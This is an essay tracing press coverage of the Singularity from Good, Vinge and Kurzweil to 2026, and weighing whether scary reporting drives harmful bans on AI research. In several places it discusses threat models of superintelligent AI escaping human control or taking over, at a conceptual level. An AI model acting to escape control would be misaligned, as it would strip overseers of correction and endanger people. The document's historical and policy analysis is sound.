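# Media coverage of the Singularity and the risk of fear-driven restrictions on AI research

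## The Singularity idea and how the press received it

The Singularity, or technological Singularity, is a predicted point at which machines smarter than people drive technical change faster than people can follow or foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its name and best-known form in the 1980s and 1990s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass readership in 2005. Some people who take the idea seriously expect an end to disease and ageing. Others expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, to escape human control and perhaps kill everyone.

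Reporters have covered the idea for more than 25 years, and people disagree about the effects of that coverage. Some researchers and policy analysts fear that frightening stories will lead the public to demand bans on AI research that would leave everyone worse off. Others answer that people have a right to know about the danger and that little will change without public pressure. A third group argues that doom stories mainly benefit the companies that build AI.

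### Three versions of the idea

The oldest version of the idea comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before 2000. It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early.

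Researchers still work with Good's loop. Forethought, a research group, now distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion: one that needs only better software, one that also needs better chip technology, and one that needs faster chip production as well.

Vinge borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it means a point at which an equation goes to infinity and stops giving useful answers. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first printed use of the idea to January 1983, in the magazine Omni. He gave the full statement ten years later at a symposium sponsored by NASA. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) treats greater-than-human intelligence as the essential feature, whether it comes from a computer that "wakes up", a large network that does the same, a very close link between a person and a computer, or a biological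 improvement of the brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He did not claim to know what would follow. Past that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded", and science-fiction writers who tried to look beyond it felt "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge was also gloomier than Good, whom he criticised for not pursuing the most disturbing consequences of the argument. Vinge argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought human extinction was one possible outcome, and might not be the worst.

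Kurzweil based his predictions on exponential growth in computing. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years, a millionfold in twenty and a billionfold in thirty. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that matching a whole human brain would take about 10 quadrillion calculations per second. He expected that much computing to cost around $1,000 by 2020, and machines to reach human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s. He dated the Singularity to 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. In the book's first chapter, which The Kurzweil Library reprints, he defined the Singularity as a period of change so fast and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed". In his version, people keep up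 with the machines by merging with them, tiny robots in the blood repair the body, and ageing becomes a problem engineers can solve.

Good described a mechanism, Vinge a limit to foresight, and Kurzweil a trend with a date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, complained on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007) that writers mashed the three into "Singularity paste". He argued that the three claims support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Extending today's curve of computing power to 2099 contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can foresee what smarter minds will do. It also contradicts Good's loop, since machines that design machines would not keep to the pace of human engineers.

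The complaint matters for the history of the coverage because Good's mechanism raises a question about control, while Kurzweil's merger raises questions about who gets to live for ever. Reporters conflated the two ideas, sometimes presenting the first as what believers in the Singularity think and sometimes the second.

### Warnings and mockery, 1998 to 2007

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction records an early example of mockery in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), where a character calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds". The Rapture is the evangelical Christian belief that God will lift the faithful to heaven before the world's last troubles. A reviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books called the phrase "clearly dismissive and ironic". It later became "the rapture of the nerds", which Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow used as the title of a novel.

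In April 2000 the technology magazine Wired published Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might endanger the human species. Joy proposed relinquishment, the deliberate giving up of research that is too dangerous, which Kurzweil later rejected. The article was newsworthy largely because Joy had co-founded Sun Microsystems, a leading computer maker, and could not be dismissed as a novelist. Nine years later, The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) still used Joy as its example of a scientist who found the Singularity plausible and unnerving, and Kurzweil as its example of an enthusiast. Tom Mitchell, a professor of AI at Carnegie Mellon University, told the paper that he had thought both men "far off in their predictions". Joy's article had helped to establish these two positions in press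 coverage, although most of the people who built AI systems held neither.

Kurzweil's book sold well and revived the joke that the Singularity was a religion. The Los Angeles Times review *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045* referred to followers of "the faith" and objected that new technology filters into social life very slowly. By 2007 Yudkowsky was listing a "dreaded fourth meaning" of the word, that some nerds somewhere had a religion. People picked up this meaning from blog posts about newspaper articles. Such ridicule misinformed readers but gave them little reason to call for legal restrictions on AI research.

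### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Joy and Kurzweil had both spoken from outside mainstream AI research. The field itself responded through the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), its main scientific society in the United States. The society's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a panel of 25 researchers to study the long-term future of AI. In the panel's terms of reference, AAAI cited Good, Vinge, popular films and "anxieties about AI in the public and scientific realms" as reasons for the study, and promised to address the myths and potential realities behind those anxieties. Most of the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The organisers chose the place partly for its symbolism, since biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another.

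In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, a coming Singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The members still wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that others could study how likely one was. The chairs observed that utopian forecasts, like catastrophic ones, frighten people because both predict radical change and often some loss of control over machines. The group on long-term concerns suggested that scientists tell people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", explain why researchers felt comfortable, and turn attention to nearer problems such as privacy and criminal misuse.

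Not everyone was reassured. David McAllester, who chaired that group, believed that a machine able to improve itself repeatedly might come within a couple of decades and would certainly come eventually, according to *The Singularity* (2009), a post by a fellow computer scientist on the blog Computational Complexity.

In July the Times put the panel on its front page. A photograph under the headline about worried scientists showed a robot that could plug itself into a socket, with the caption "Servant now, master later?" The article was calmer, and reported that the researchers generally discounted the idea of a centralised superintelligence and worried more about jobs, criminals and robots that kill without a human decision. Horvitz told the paper that technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the Rapture. The Computational Complexity post said the whole thing read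 a bit like bad science fiction. The headline was not false, since the scientists did worry about several things. But the panel had wanted to reassure the public, and the coverage presented its members as afraid of being outsmarted.

Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, told the Times that scientists should engage the public before opinion hardens. Once the sides are entrenched, he said, as they were over genetically modified food, "people talk right past each other".

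### Immortality on the cover, 2011

In January 2011 NPR, the American public radio network, broadcast Martin Kaste's report "The Singularity: Humanity's Last Invention?" The report took its theme from Good and featured people from the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that wanted to make sure a future superintelligence would not harm people. The institute later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

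Time (2011) followed in February with a long article by Lev Grossman that had a different emphasis. The cover line was "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". Grossman described mice that grew younger in a Harvard laboratory, Kurzweil's regimen of up to 200 pills and supplements a day, and a Singularity conference with the air of "Davos and UFO convention". He urged readers to take the idea seriously but also reported the Rapture jibe. He included the chance that computers might "turn on humanity and annihilate us" in a list of theories, and later conceded that nobody could remove the risk.

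The Time article also mixes different ideas of the Singularity, which is what Yudkowsky meant by "paste." Grossman made Vinge's claim that nobody can predict what smarter-than-human minds will do, since anyone who could would be as smart as they are. He later gave Kurzweil's date and billionfold figure without noting that they fit poorly with that claim. He also quoted Good's famous passage, which discussions of the Singularity rarely leave out, according to an excerpt in Gizmodo. His quotation included the line about the last invention people need ever make but stopped just before Good's condition about docility and control.

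Other outlets interpreted the article differently. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, welcomed the "generally favorable coverage". The Week's *TIME's report on our robotic future* presented the article as an ominous warning that the human species might be obsolete by 2045. The Next Web's *The Singularity hits mainstream, but what more have we learned?* (2011) announced that a fringe topic had become mainstream.

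### The open letter of January 2015

Four years later, a much drier document fared worse in the press. On 2 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute hosted about 70 researchers in San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a private conference on AI safety. The institute was a young nonprofit concerned with existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It then published an open letter titled "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence".

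The signatories wrote that AI research was making steady progress and that its potential benefits were huge, possibly including an end to disease and poverty. They wanted researchers to work on "maximizing the societal benefit of AI" as well as on making it more capable, and to study how to gain the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Their language hardly gets darker than "pitfalls", and they did not ask anyone to do less research. Yet Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) reports that CNET and BBC News presented the letter as a call to protect humanity from machines and to rein in AI research.

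Popular Science blamed haste and the hunt for clicks. Neither outlet had quoted anyone who helped write the letter, and reporters habitually relied instead on Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who were not AI researchers. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel and contributed to the letter, said that he and his colleagues had hoped to show the press that an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost entirely on a takeover.

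Popular Science soon had to qualify its rebuttal. The letter's companion document did have a section on superintelligence, and within days Musk promised the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The magazine added a note saying it might have underplayed the organisers' interest in the subject. Selman's slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, were also less reassuring than his interview. In them he recalled that the 2009 panel had found warnings from outside the field too alarmist, but reported that five years later "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically. He also told Popular Science that it was much less clear whether computers would ever be great programmers or mathematicians, a doubt that progress in AI has since made outdated. CNET and the BBC misreported the letter, but they described the fears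 of some of the people behind it more accurately than Popular Science acknowledged.

### From danger to politics

After 2015, reporters usually began their stories with danger, even when they wanted to play it down. Markoff's New York Times article on robotics from that May, *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (2015), began with killer robots in films and the fears of Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates. Goode (2018), in *Life, but not as we know it*, a study of AI in popular culture, found that journalists used Skynet, the murderous computer system of the Terminator films, both as shorthand for the threat and to mock anyone who believed in it.

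By 2021, according to AI100's *How has public sentiment towards AI evolved*, part of a long-running study based at Stanford University, coverage focused on biased systems, disinformation and faked video, and many people had begun to worry less about robot overlords and more about jobs and inequality. Conversational chatbots then brought the fear of robot overlords back into the news. In June 2023, a few months after the first of that year's open letters on AI risk, Axios' *The singularity is here, again* described extinction and immortality as the two outcomes that believers expect, and rated the threat "minimal".

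Kaste returned to the subject for NPR in September 2025, in Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025). This time the headline had no question mark and didn't mention the Singularity. The story was about Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and headed the organisation that had once been the Singularity Institute. According to a photo caption, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, had signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023. In 2011 this fear had been limited to a small institute and some novelists. By the end of 2026, after a wave of public alarm that September, it was ordinary political news, which reporters followed through bills, lawsuits and election campaigns.

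### Framing and agenda-setting

Media scholars distinguish two ways such coverage might affect people. One is framing, the choice of which aspect of a subject to stress and the effect of that choice on readers. An editor could have headlined the 2009 Times article "AI experts doubt machine takeover" without changing a fact in it. Goode argues that science fiction has entrenched a frame in which technology either serves people or enslaves them, and the caption about servant and master fits it exactly. AI100 objects to another frame, the contest between humans and machines, because it hides the people who decide what AI systems do. Scare coverage is reporting that emphasizes catastrophe or loss of control. Like any frame, it can be accurate and may carry a sound warning. The effect of a frame is therefore hard to measure outside an experiment, since a frightened reader may be responding to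 the emphasis or to the facts.

Agenda-setting means that the more coverage an issue gets, the more important people and politicians think it is. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named the effect in 1972, after they found that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, ranked the issues of the 1968 presidential election much as the news media had. Tone matters less here than in framing, so a headline that tells readers not to worry about the Terminator still adds to the coverage. According to AI100, members of the US Congress used AI-related words more than ten times as often in the 2017–18 session as in earlier ones. This is consistent with agenda-setting but doesn't prove it, because the technology was advancing quickly in those years and politicians may have been reacting to the same events as reporters. Even when an issue is on the agenda, that doesn't determine what people will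 want done about it.

### Four kinds of restriction

The press has been imprecise about that last question. The 2009 Times article described scientists debating "limits on research", and headlines in 2015 said they wanted to rein research in. Such phrases could refer to any of four restrictions, meaning binding limits on AI work, that differ in what stops, for how long, and who decides.

A ban forbids an activity indefinitely. Vinge's example, taken from fiction, was a law against building "a machine in the form of the mind of man". Real bans can be far narrower, such as a ban on one police use of face recognition.

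A pause stops work for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The usual model is the 1970s pause in recombinant DNA research, when scientists halted certain experiments, met at Asilomar, drew up guidelines and started again. That pause was voluntary, so it was not strictly a restriction, but a compulsory one would work the same way. A pause is hard to tell from a ban if nobody can say what would end it.

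An approval rule lets work go ahead once some authority has checked it, as regulators check new medicines before companies may sell them. The rule's effect depends almost entirely on the standard, which can be so lax that it stops nothing or so strict that no developer can meet it, which amounts to a ban.

An indirect limit leaves AI research legal but restricts something it needs, such as advanced chips, electricity or land for data centers. People can support such a limit for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, including data center noise and worry about their power bills. It can slow AI development even if legislators never vote on the Singularity.

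Arguments about scare coverage go wrong when they confuse different kinds of restriction. Someone who tells a pollster that the government should test AI models before release has endorsed an approval rule, and may well oppose a ban. Similarly, if a ban drove research abroad, that would be poor evidence that an approval rule must do so too.

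## The case that frightening coverage will bring harmful bans

Most critics of scare coverage don't think AI is harmless. They worry about what frightened people will do. Voters who believe that machines may kill them will want someone to stop the machines, politicians will want the credit for doing so, and a law written in that mood may stop medical research and even safety research as well. The argument makes four claims:

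1. News coverage exaggerates the danger of AI.
2. The exaggeration makes the public more afraid.
3. Public fear leads governments to restrict AI research.
4. The restrictions leave people worse off.

The conclusion depends on every step in this argument. If the coverage is accurate, fear is a sensible response and the complaint against journalists fails, although a particular restriction may still be a mistake. If readers ignore the stories, or legislators ignore frightened voters, research continues as before. If a restriction prevents a disaster, people are better off, however lurid the stories that led to it.

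Even if each of the four claims is likely, the outcome they lead to may not be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first claim has a 70% chance of being true, and that each later claim has a 70% chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. If each claim's chance were 90%, the result would be about 66%, and at 50% it would be about 6%.

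A 24% chance may be worth acting on if the harm is large. If a careless ban would delay a treatment long enough to cause a million deaths, a 24% chance of that ban means 240,000 expected deaths, which would justify a good deal of effort to write calmer headlines. People who fear extinction reason the same way, with a larger loss and often a smaller probability, so anyone who uses this reasoning to oppose a ban has to take it seriously as an argument for one.

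### Vinge on prohibition

The claim that bans do harm is older than the complaint about the press. In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because each advance in automation gives its owner a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic. A law or custom against such advances, he wrote, "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

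This supports the last step of the argument but fits poorly with the rest. Vinge thought fear would make no difference to the outcome, while later writers think it could deprive the world of AI's benefits. A ban that every country obeyed would deprive people of those benefits without letting any rival pull ahead. If only some countries obeyed it, rivals would pull ahead and the benefits would still arrive, perhaps later and from less careful developers. Advocates often list both harms together, but a partly obeyed ban could cause only some of each, not both in full.

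Vinge also argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able than a machine without them, so competition would favour the dangerous machine. If he was right, voluntary safety work would fail as surely as legislation. Even so, he thought people were free to choose some of the Singularity's starting conditions. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off, although people might not know which small change was the right one.

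In *Deep Dive*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong thought Vinge had described the present race between AI companies and between countries, which continues despite what the commentator called overwhelming public opinion against its pace. That reading suggests that a ban would be futile and that public fear does not easily lead to one.

### Joy, Kurzweil and how much to give up

Joy's essay in Wired gave opponents of bans a specific proposal to attack. According to a news report from the time, reposted by the farm-policy institute IATP, Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge and called this relinquishment the only realistic alternative he could see. He noted that the United States had already given up developing biological weapons, and thought that checking compliance in the new fields would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics.

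Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted most of Joy's account of the dangers, which he had helped to bring to Joy's attention, but objected to Joy's remedy of giving up whole fields. He argued that this would mean telling millions of people with cancer that nobody would develop their treatments, and that it would be "economic suicide" for any company or country that tried it. He also doubted that a field such as nanotechnology was separate enough to ban, since it grew out of a trend towards smaller parts in every branch of technology.

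His best-known objection was that broad bans would push the work underground, beyond the restraint of ethics or regulation. "Less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would then have a monopoly on deadly expertise, and the people who might have built defences would have stopped learning how. In *The Singularity Is Near* he also objected that only a worldwide totalitarian system could halt progress across all these fields, and that even this would probably fail because the underground work would tend towards destructive uses.

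But Kurzweil supported some restrictions. He favored what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a Foresight Institute guideline that nanotechnologists should not build machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment. He said he and Joy disagreed about the "granularity" of relinquishment. He also wanted oversight by regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police, which is in tension with his later worry about totalitarian control. Max More, a founder of the transhumanist Extropy Institute, was less accommodating, and in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* he called global relinquishment an obviously unrealistic policy.

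Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that people could manage such dangers without broad bans. Defences had developed alongside the viruses, and he estimated the damage at well under 0.1 per cent of the benefit people got from computers and networks. He admitted that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that the response to a deadlier threat would be "vastly more intense". He was relying on alarm to make people protect themselves, while critics of scare coverage expect it to lead to bad laws.

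### The Luddite Award

Vinge and Kurzweil had argued against bans. In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, used that argument to criticize the people warning about AI. It nominated AI "alarmists" for its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The next month it announced that they had won. ITIF named Musk and Bill Gates among the "alarmists."

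Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, replied on Christmas Eve. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, noted that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had also thought superhuman machines might be a problem for humanity. If those two were Luddites, they wrote, the word had lost its meaning. They said the movement for beneficial AI aimed to keep AI beneficial so that research could continue, not to slow research down.

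ITIF had warned that talk of long-term safety might reduce funding for AI. Russell and Tegmark answered that AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years when the debate intensified, including a billion dollars for a new organisation, OpenAI. The boom of the following decade strengthened that answer. They also argued that if nobody worked on safety, a local failure of control, like the "flash crash" on the stock market, could damage public confidence and slow research. On this view, a backlash is most likely to follow an accident, and safety research helps protect the field from such accidents.

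Like Joy, they cited the bans on biological and chemical weapons. Biologists and chemists had supported these bans, and both sciences continued to flourish. This precedent is evidence against the claim that every restriction destroys a field. But the treaties banned a use, which is close to Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment, so they provide little evidence about the effects of banning a whole line of research.

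ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, made the full argument six months later in *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future* (2016). He wrote that critics driven by fear, opportunism or ignorance were spreading horror stories, and that a "click-hungry" press amplified them. He thought the public was close to accepting the stories as true, which created a real risk that policymakers would try to slow AI down. He expected a slowdown to bring lower income growth, slower progress in health care and the environment, and smaller improvements in many goods and services.

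Atkinson asked governments to replace the precautionary principle, which favours holding a technology back until someone has shown that it is safe, with an "innovation principle". He wanted them to assume that AI will be fundamentally good and to deal with risks "if and when they arise". This is sensible for mistakes people can notice and correct, such as a biased hiring program, but not for a risk that nobody would survive to correct. The principle therefore depends on such risks being negligible, as Atkinson thought they were. He wrote that we would be lucky if machines became smart enough "to make us a sandwich", and that people would never build human-level machines that were not largely safe. Progress in AI has since made the sandwich remark look badly wrong, and the first step of the argument needs a better defence than he gave it.

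### Stanford's warning about fear

A larger and more cautious panel of 17 people, mostly AI researchers, published a similar warning that September in *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). The panel wrote in the executive summary that if people mainly fear and distrust AI, the result will be missteps that hold the technology back or "drive it underground", and that these would get in the way of important work on making AI safe and reliable.

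If alarm drives AI research into secret laboratories, outsiders cannot inspect it, and safety researchers lose access to the systems they need to study. This is the critics' strongest argument, because it gives even people who fear AI a reason to dislike frightening coverage.

The panel returned to the subject near the end of the report. It thought pressure for "more" and "tougher" regulation was inevitable. It warned that misunderstanding of AI, combined with scare stories, "could fuel opposition" to technologies that would help everybody, which it considered a tragic mistake. It also thought regulation would be counterproductive if it stifled innovation or moved it to other jurisdictions. The warning about opposition is more cautious than the summary, where the panel said that missteps "will result". In neither passage does the panel cite a case in which public fear had driven research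 underground, so the warning rests only on the judgement of experienced people.

The panel opposed attempts to regulate "AI" in general, because nobody can define AI clearly and the risks differ from one use to another, but it expected various industries to need their own rules. It also wanted governments to hire people who understood the technology, since officials without that knowledge may refuse a promising application out of caution, or take a company's word and approve a dangerous one. As a guide to writing those rules, it pointed to a study of privacy law in five countries. Strict, detailed rules in Spain and France had encouraged companies to do the minimum needed to avoid fines. In Germany and the United States, vaguer goals combined with tough demands for transparency and real enforcement had led companies to take privacy more seriously.

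The panel also assumed that there was little to fear. It found "no cause for concern" that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and thought a race of superhuman robots was probably impossible. Five years later, in the project's next report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues (2021) described many concerns and harms as "no longer hypothetical", though they were referring more to social and ethical problems than to a machine takeover. Still, the panel's warning against fear depended on its estimate of the danger, and experts had now revised part of that estimate.

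### The technopanic argument

Critics of scare coverage now often call it a technopanic. The fullest statement of this case is *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024), by Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley. They define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology. Such a response can be justified, so a technopanic in this sense need not involve exaggeration. They accept that algorithms "can pose real threats" and that many critics argue calmly. They object to appeals to fear and inflated threats, which they think crowd out reasoned discussion and push policymakers towards rules that could discourage or stop useful innovation.

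People who make this case argue that the press exaggerates because frightening stories sell. A Guardian editor reported that the paper's worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its best-case ones. A Financial Times column about slowing the race to "God-like AI" was the paper's most-read story online on the day it appeared. Newsrooms have also shrunk, which leaves reporters less time for careful work. This explains why editors choose frightening stories, but it doesn't show that the stories are exaggerated, because a true story can also frighten people and sell well.

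Their better evidence concerns an open letter from March 2023. In it, the Future of Life Institute called on laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Researchers who interviewed early signatories found that most of them did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described, and one disagreed with almost every line. Reporters who treated the thousands of signatures as predictions of doom therefore misled their readers.

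The letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. Tegmark had denied in 2015 that his movement wanted to slow AI research, but by 2023 his own institute was asking for that, which made ITIF's suspicion seem more reasonable than it had at the time.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues rely on polls to link coverage to fear, and they think the most useful is one that Monmouth University ran twice. It found that the share of Americans who were somewhat or very worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% in 2015 to 56% in 2023. They describe a New York Times story about a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot as the turning point in the coverage, but Monmouth published its second poll the day before that story appeared. The pause letter came five weeks after the story, so neither can have caused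 the rise. Figures from the Pew Research Center fit the argument better, since the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. But millions of people were also trying chatbots for themselves in those months.

The evidence that fear leads to laws is weaker. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues count nearly 600 AI bills in the American states and nearly 100 in Congress by April 2024, but bills are easy to introduce and most fail. They concede that most governments had not acted on the more extreme proposals. Their clearest example of an actual ban is Italy's block on ChatGPT, which lasted about a month in 2023, but the Italian authorities acted over privacy. They also cite the great public panic over electricity when it was new to show how much people would have lost if policymakers had acted on it, but that panic did not lead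 to a ban.

As an example of the harm fear can do, they say that fear of nuclear weapons spread to nuclear power and held back cheap energy for decades. They quote Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in Time, in which he said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that preventing catastrophe might take mass surveillance. They argue that a single world authority over AI could cause wars between countries competing to control it, and that global totalitarianism would itself be an existential risk. They are applying Kurzweil's objection about oppressive control to people who have proposed some of those controls.

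The most harmful restrictions are also the least likely. Few legislatures will vote for airstrikes or a world government, while many might vote for a testing requirement, which would do much less damage if it were a mistake. An estimate of the danger has to multiply the probability of each restriction by the harm that same restriction would do. Combining the probability of the mild rule with the harm of the extreme one greatly overstates the danger.

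Weiss-Blatt and colleagues expect the alarm to fade once people know the technology better, as they think earlier panics did. In that case, lasting harm would require legislators to act near the peak of the alarm and then leave the law in place. Some proposals are designed to last. Michael Cuenco, an editor at the journal American Affairs, called for an indefinite ban on AI and for industry codes that would be "politically difficult to loosen".

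Optimists exaggerate too, but Weiss-Blatt worries less about them. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she argues that optimists build things while "doomsayers" try to pause or stop the work by any means necessary. She notes that stringent bills followed shortly after the terrifying headlines of 2023, but they also followed the release of ChatGPT, which gave legislators a separate reason to take an interest.

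### Who pays the critics and the people they criticise

In the same article, Weiss-Blatt tells journalists covering fears of uncontrollable AI to ask who is giving the warning, which ideas shaped it, and who pays for the work. She and her colleagues report that Musk was the Future of Life Institute's main funder until 2021, when the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave it $665.8 million. They also report that the Center for AI Safety, which organised a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023, got most of its 2022 funding from Open Philanthropy. This grant-maker is linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good.

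Her questions apply equally to the people who warn against panic. Weiss-Blatt is a communications researcher and a former visiting fellow at the University of Southern California. Adam Thierer works for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Taylor Barkley is director of public policy at the Abundance Institute. Stanford's 2016 panel included people from Microsoft Research, Google's sister company X and Rethink Robotics, though most members came from universities. According to the technology news site GeekWire, a gift from Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and his wife funds the whole project. Rodney Brooks of Rethink Robotics sat on the panel and had also advised Atkinson on his paper, so the two warnings of 2016 were not wholly independent.

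People on both sides probably believe what they write, but funding can still determine who has the time to write reports and the staff to send them to legislators.

### The comparison with Covid

The argument became prominent again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, warned on television and in the press that self-improving AI might be able to take over the world by the end of the decade. *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses*, published by the conservative outlet The Daily Wire, listed Variety, Time and NBC News among those that had run the story, and described Coxon's message as a pitch for government regulation and slower innovation.

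Two weeks later the American writer Michael Lind compared fears of AI extinction to the panic over Covid, a comparison many on the right had come close to making. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, subtitled "Rushed regulation is bad regulation" and published by the British site UnHerd, Lind (2026) argued that existing laws, with some changes, could deal with any threat from AI. He rejected both industry self-regulation and a comprehensive new law because, he wrote, each treats AI as a single technology when it is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security. Stanford's panel had said much the same ten years earlier. The argument is strong for medical software but weak for the danger Coxon described, because a system that escapes human control does not fall under any one industry's regulator.

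Lind was reassured by an unlikely agreement between President Trump and Lina Khan, who had led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Trump had promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and to rely on existing criminal and civil law, and Khan had written that AI companies were not exempt from existing laws. But Khan had added that officials "can and must" pursue new efforts alongside those laws, so she was further from Lind's position than he suggested. Trump's response is also poor evidence that scares lead to bans, because he answered a national scare by promising to support the industry.

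Other writers use Covid mainly to attack experts. The Spectator's *No sacred cows* lists the pandemic among supposed existential risks that the expert class handled badly, and observes that elites have panicked over every new technology since the printing press. Those false alarms are some reason to doubt the current one about AI, though none of the earlier technologies could act on its own.

The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* argues, more usefully, that a state acting to prevent a catastrophe loses the feedback that would show whether it is wrong. Officials can describe failures as necessities, shift the burden to other people, and cite security to keep their reasons secret. If the catastrophe does not come, they can say that the policy worked. The writer thinks Covid gives little reason to trust regulators to resist doing this. The missing feedback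 is a real weakness of rules against events that have never happened, and it explains how a mistaken restriction could outlast the fear that produced it. Covid does not illustrate that persistence well, however, because most governments lifted their emergency restrictions within about three years. Legislators would have to revisit an AI law that expired unless they renewed it, but they could leave an indefinite ban in place without reviewing it.

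## The case that the public must be told and involved

People who want the public to hear about the dangers of AI make two arguments. The democratic argument is that anyone who bears a risk should have a say in whether to take it, whatever they decide. The protective argument is that the danger is real, companies will not stop by themselves, and governments will act only under public pressure.

Campaigners often treat the democratic and protective arguments as one, but they lead to different conclusions if a well-informed public decides to go ahead with building superintelligence. A believer in the democratic argument would have to accept that decision, while someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would see it as a disaster. The arguments also need different evidence. The democratic argument does not depend on the size of the danger, because people may refuse even a small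 risk if they gain nothing from it. The protective argument fails if the danger is negligible or if public pressure doesn't move governments.

### Engaging people before the decisions

Scholars developed the theory behind the democratic argument for other technologies, largely in Britain, after a bitter dispute over genetically modified crops. *See-through Science* (Wilsdon and Willis, 2004), a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, described how British scientists had changed their approach to the public. From the mid-1980s they tried to teach people more science, on the assumption, which critics call the deficit model, that ignorance lay behind public mistrust. After a House of Lords report in 2000 detected "a new mood for dialogue", they turned to consultations, focus groups and citizens' juries, in which ordinary people question experts and reach a conclusion. Wilsdon and Willis wanted to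 move engagement "upstream", to a stage when researchers and funders can still change course.

Their main example of engaging too late is GM Nation?, a debate that the British government sponsored in 2003. Ministers never made clear how they would use the results, and the biotechnology companies had already committed themselves to their products. The National Consumer Council said the process gave the impression of "consultation without inclusion". *Moving engagement upstream* (Rogers-Hayden, 2007) similarly warned that engagement on nanotechnology may serve only "token purposes" if commercial commitments have already settled the important decisions.

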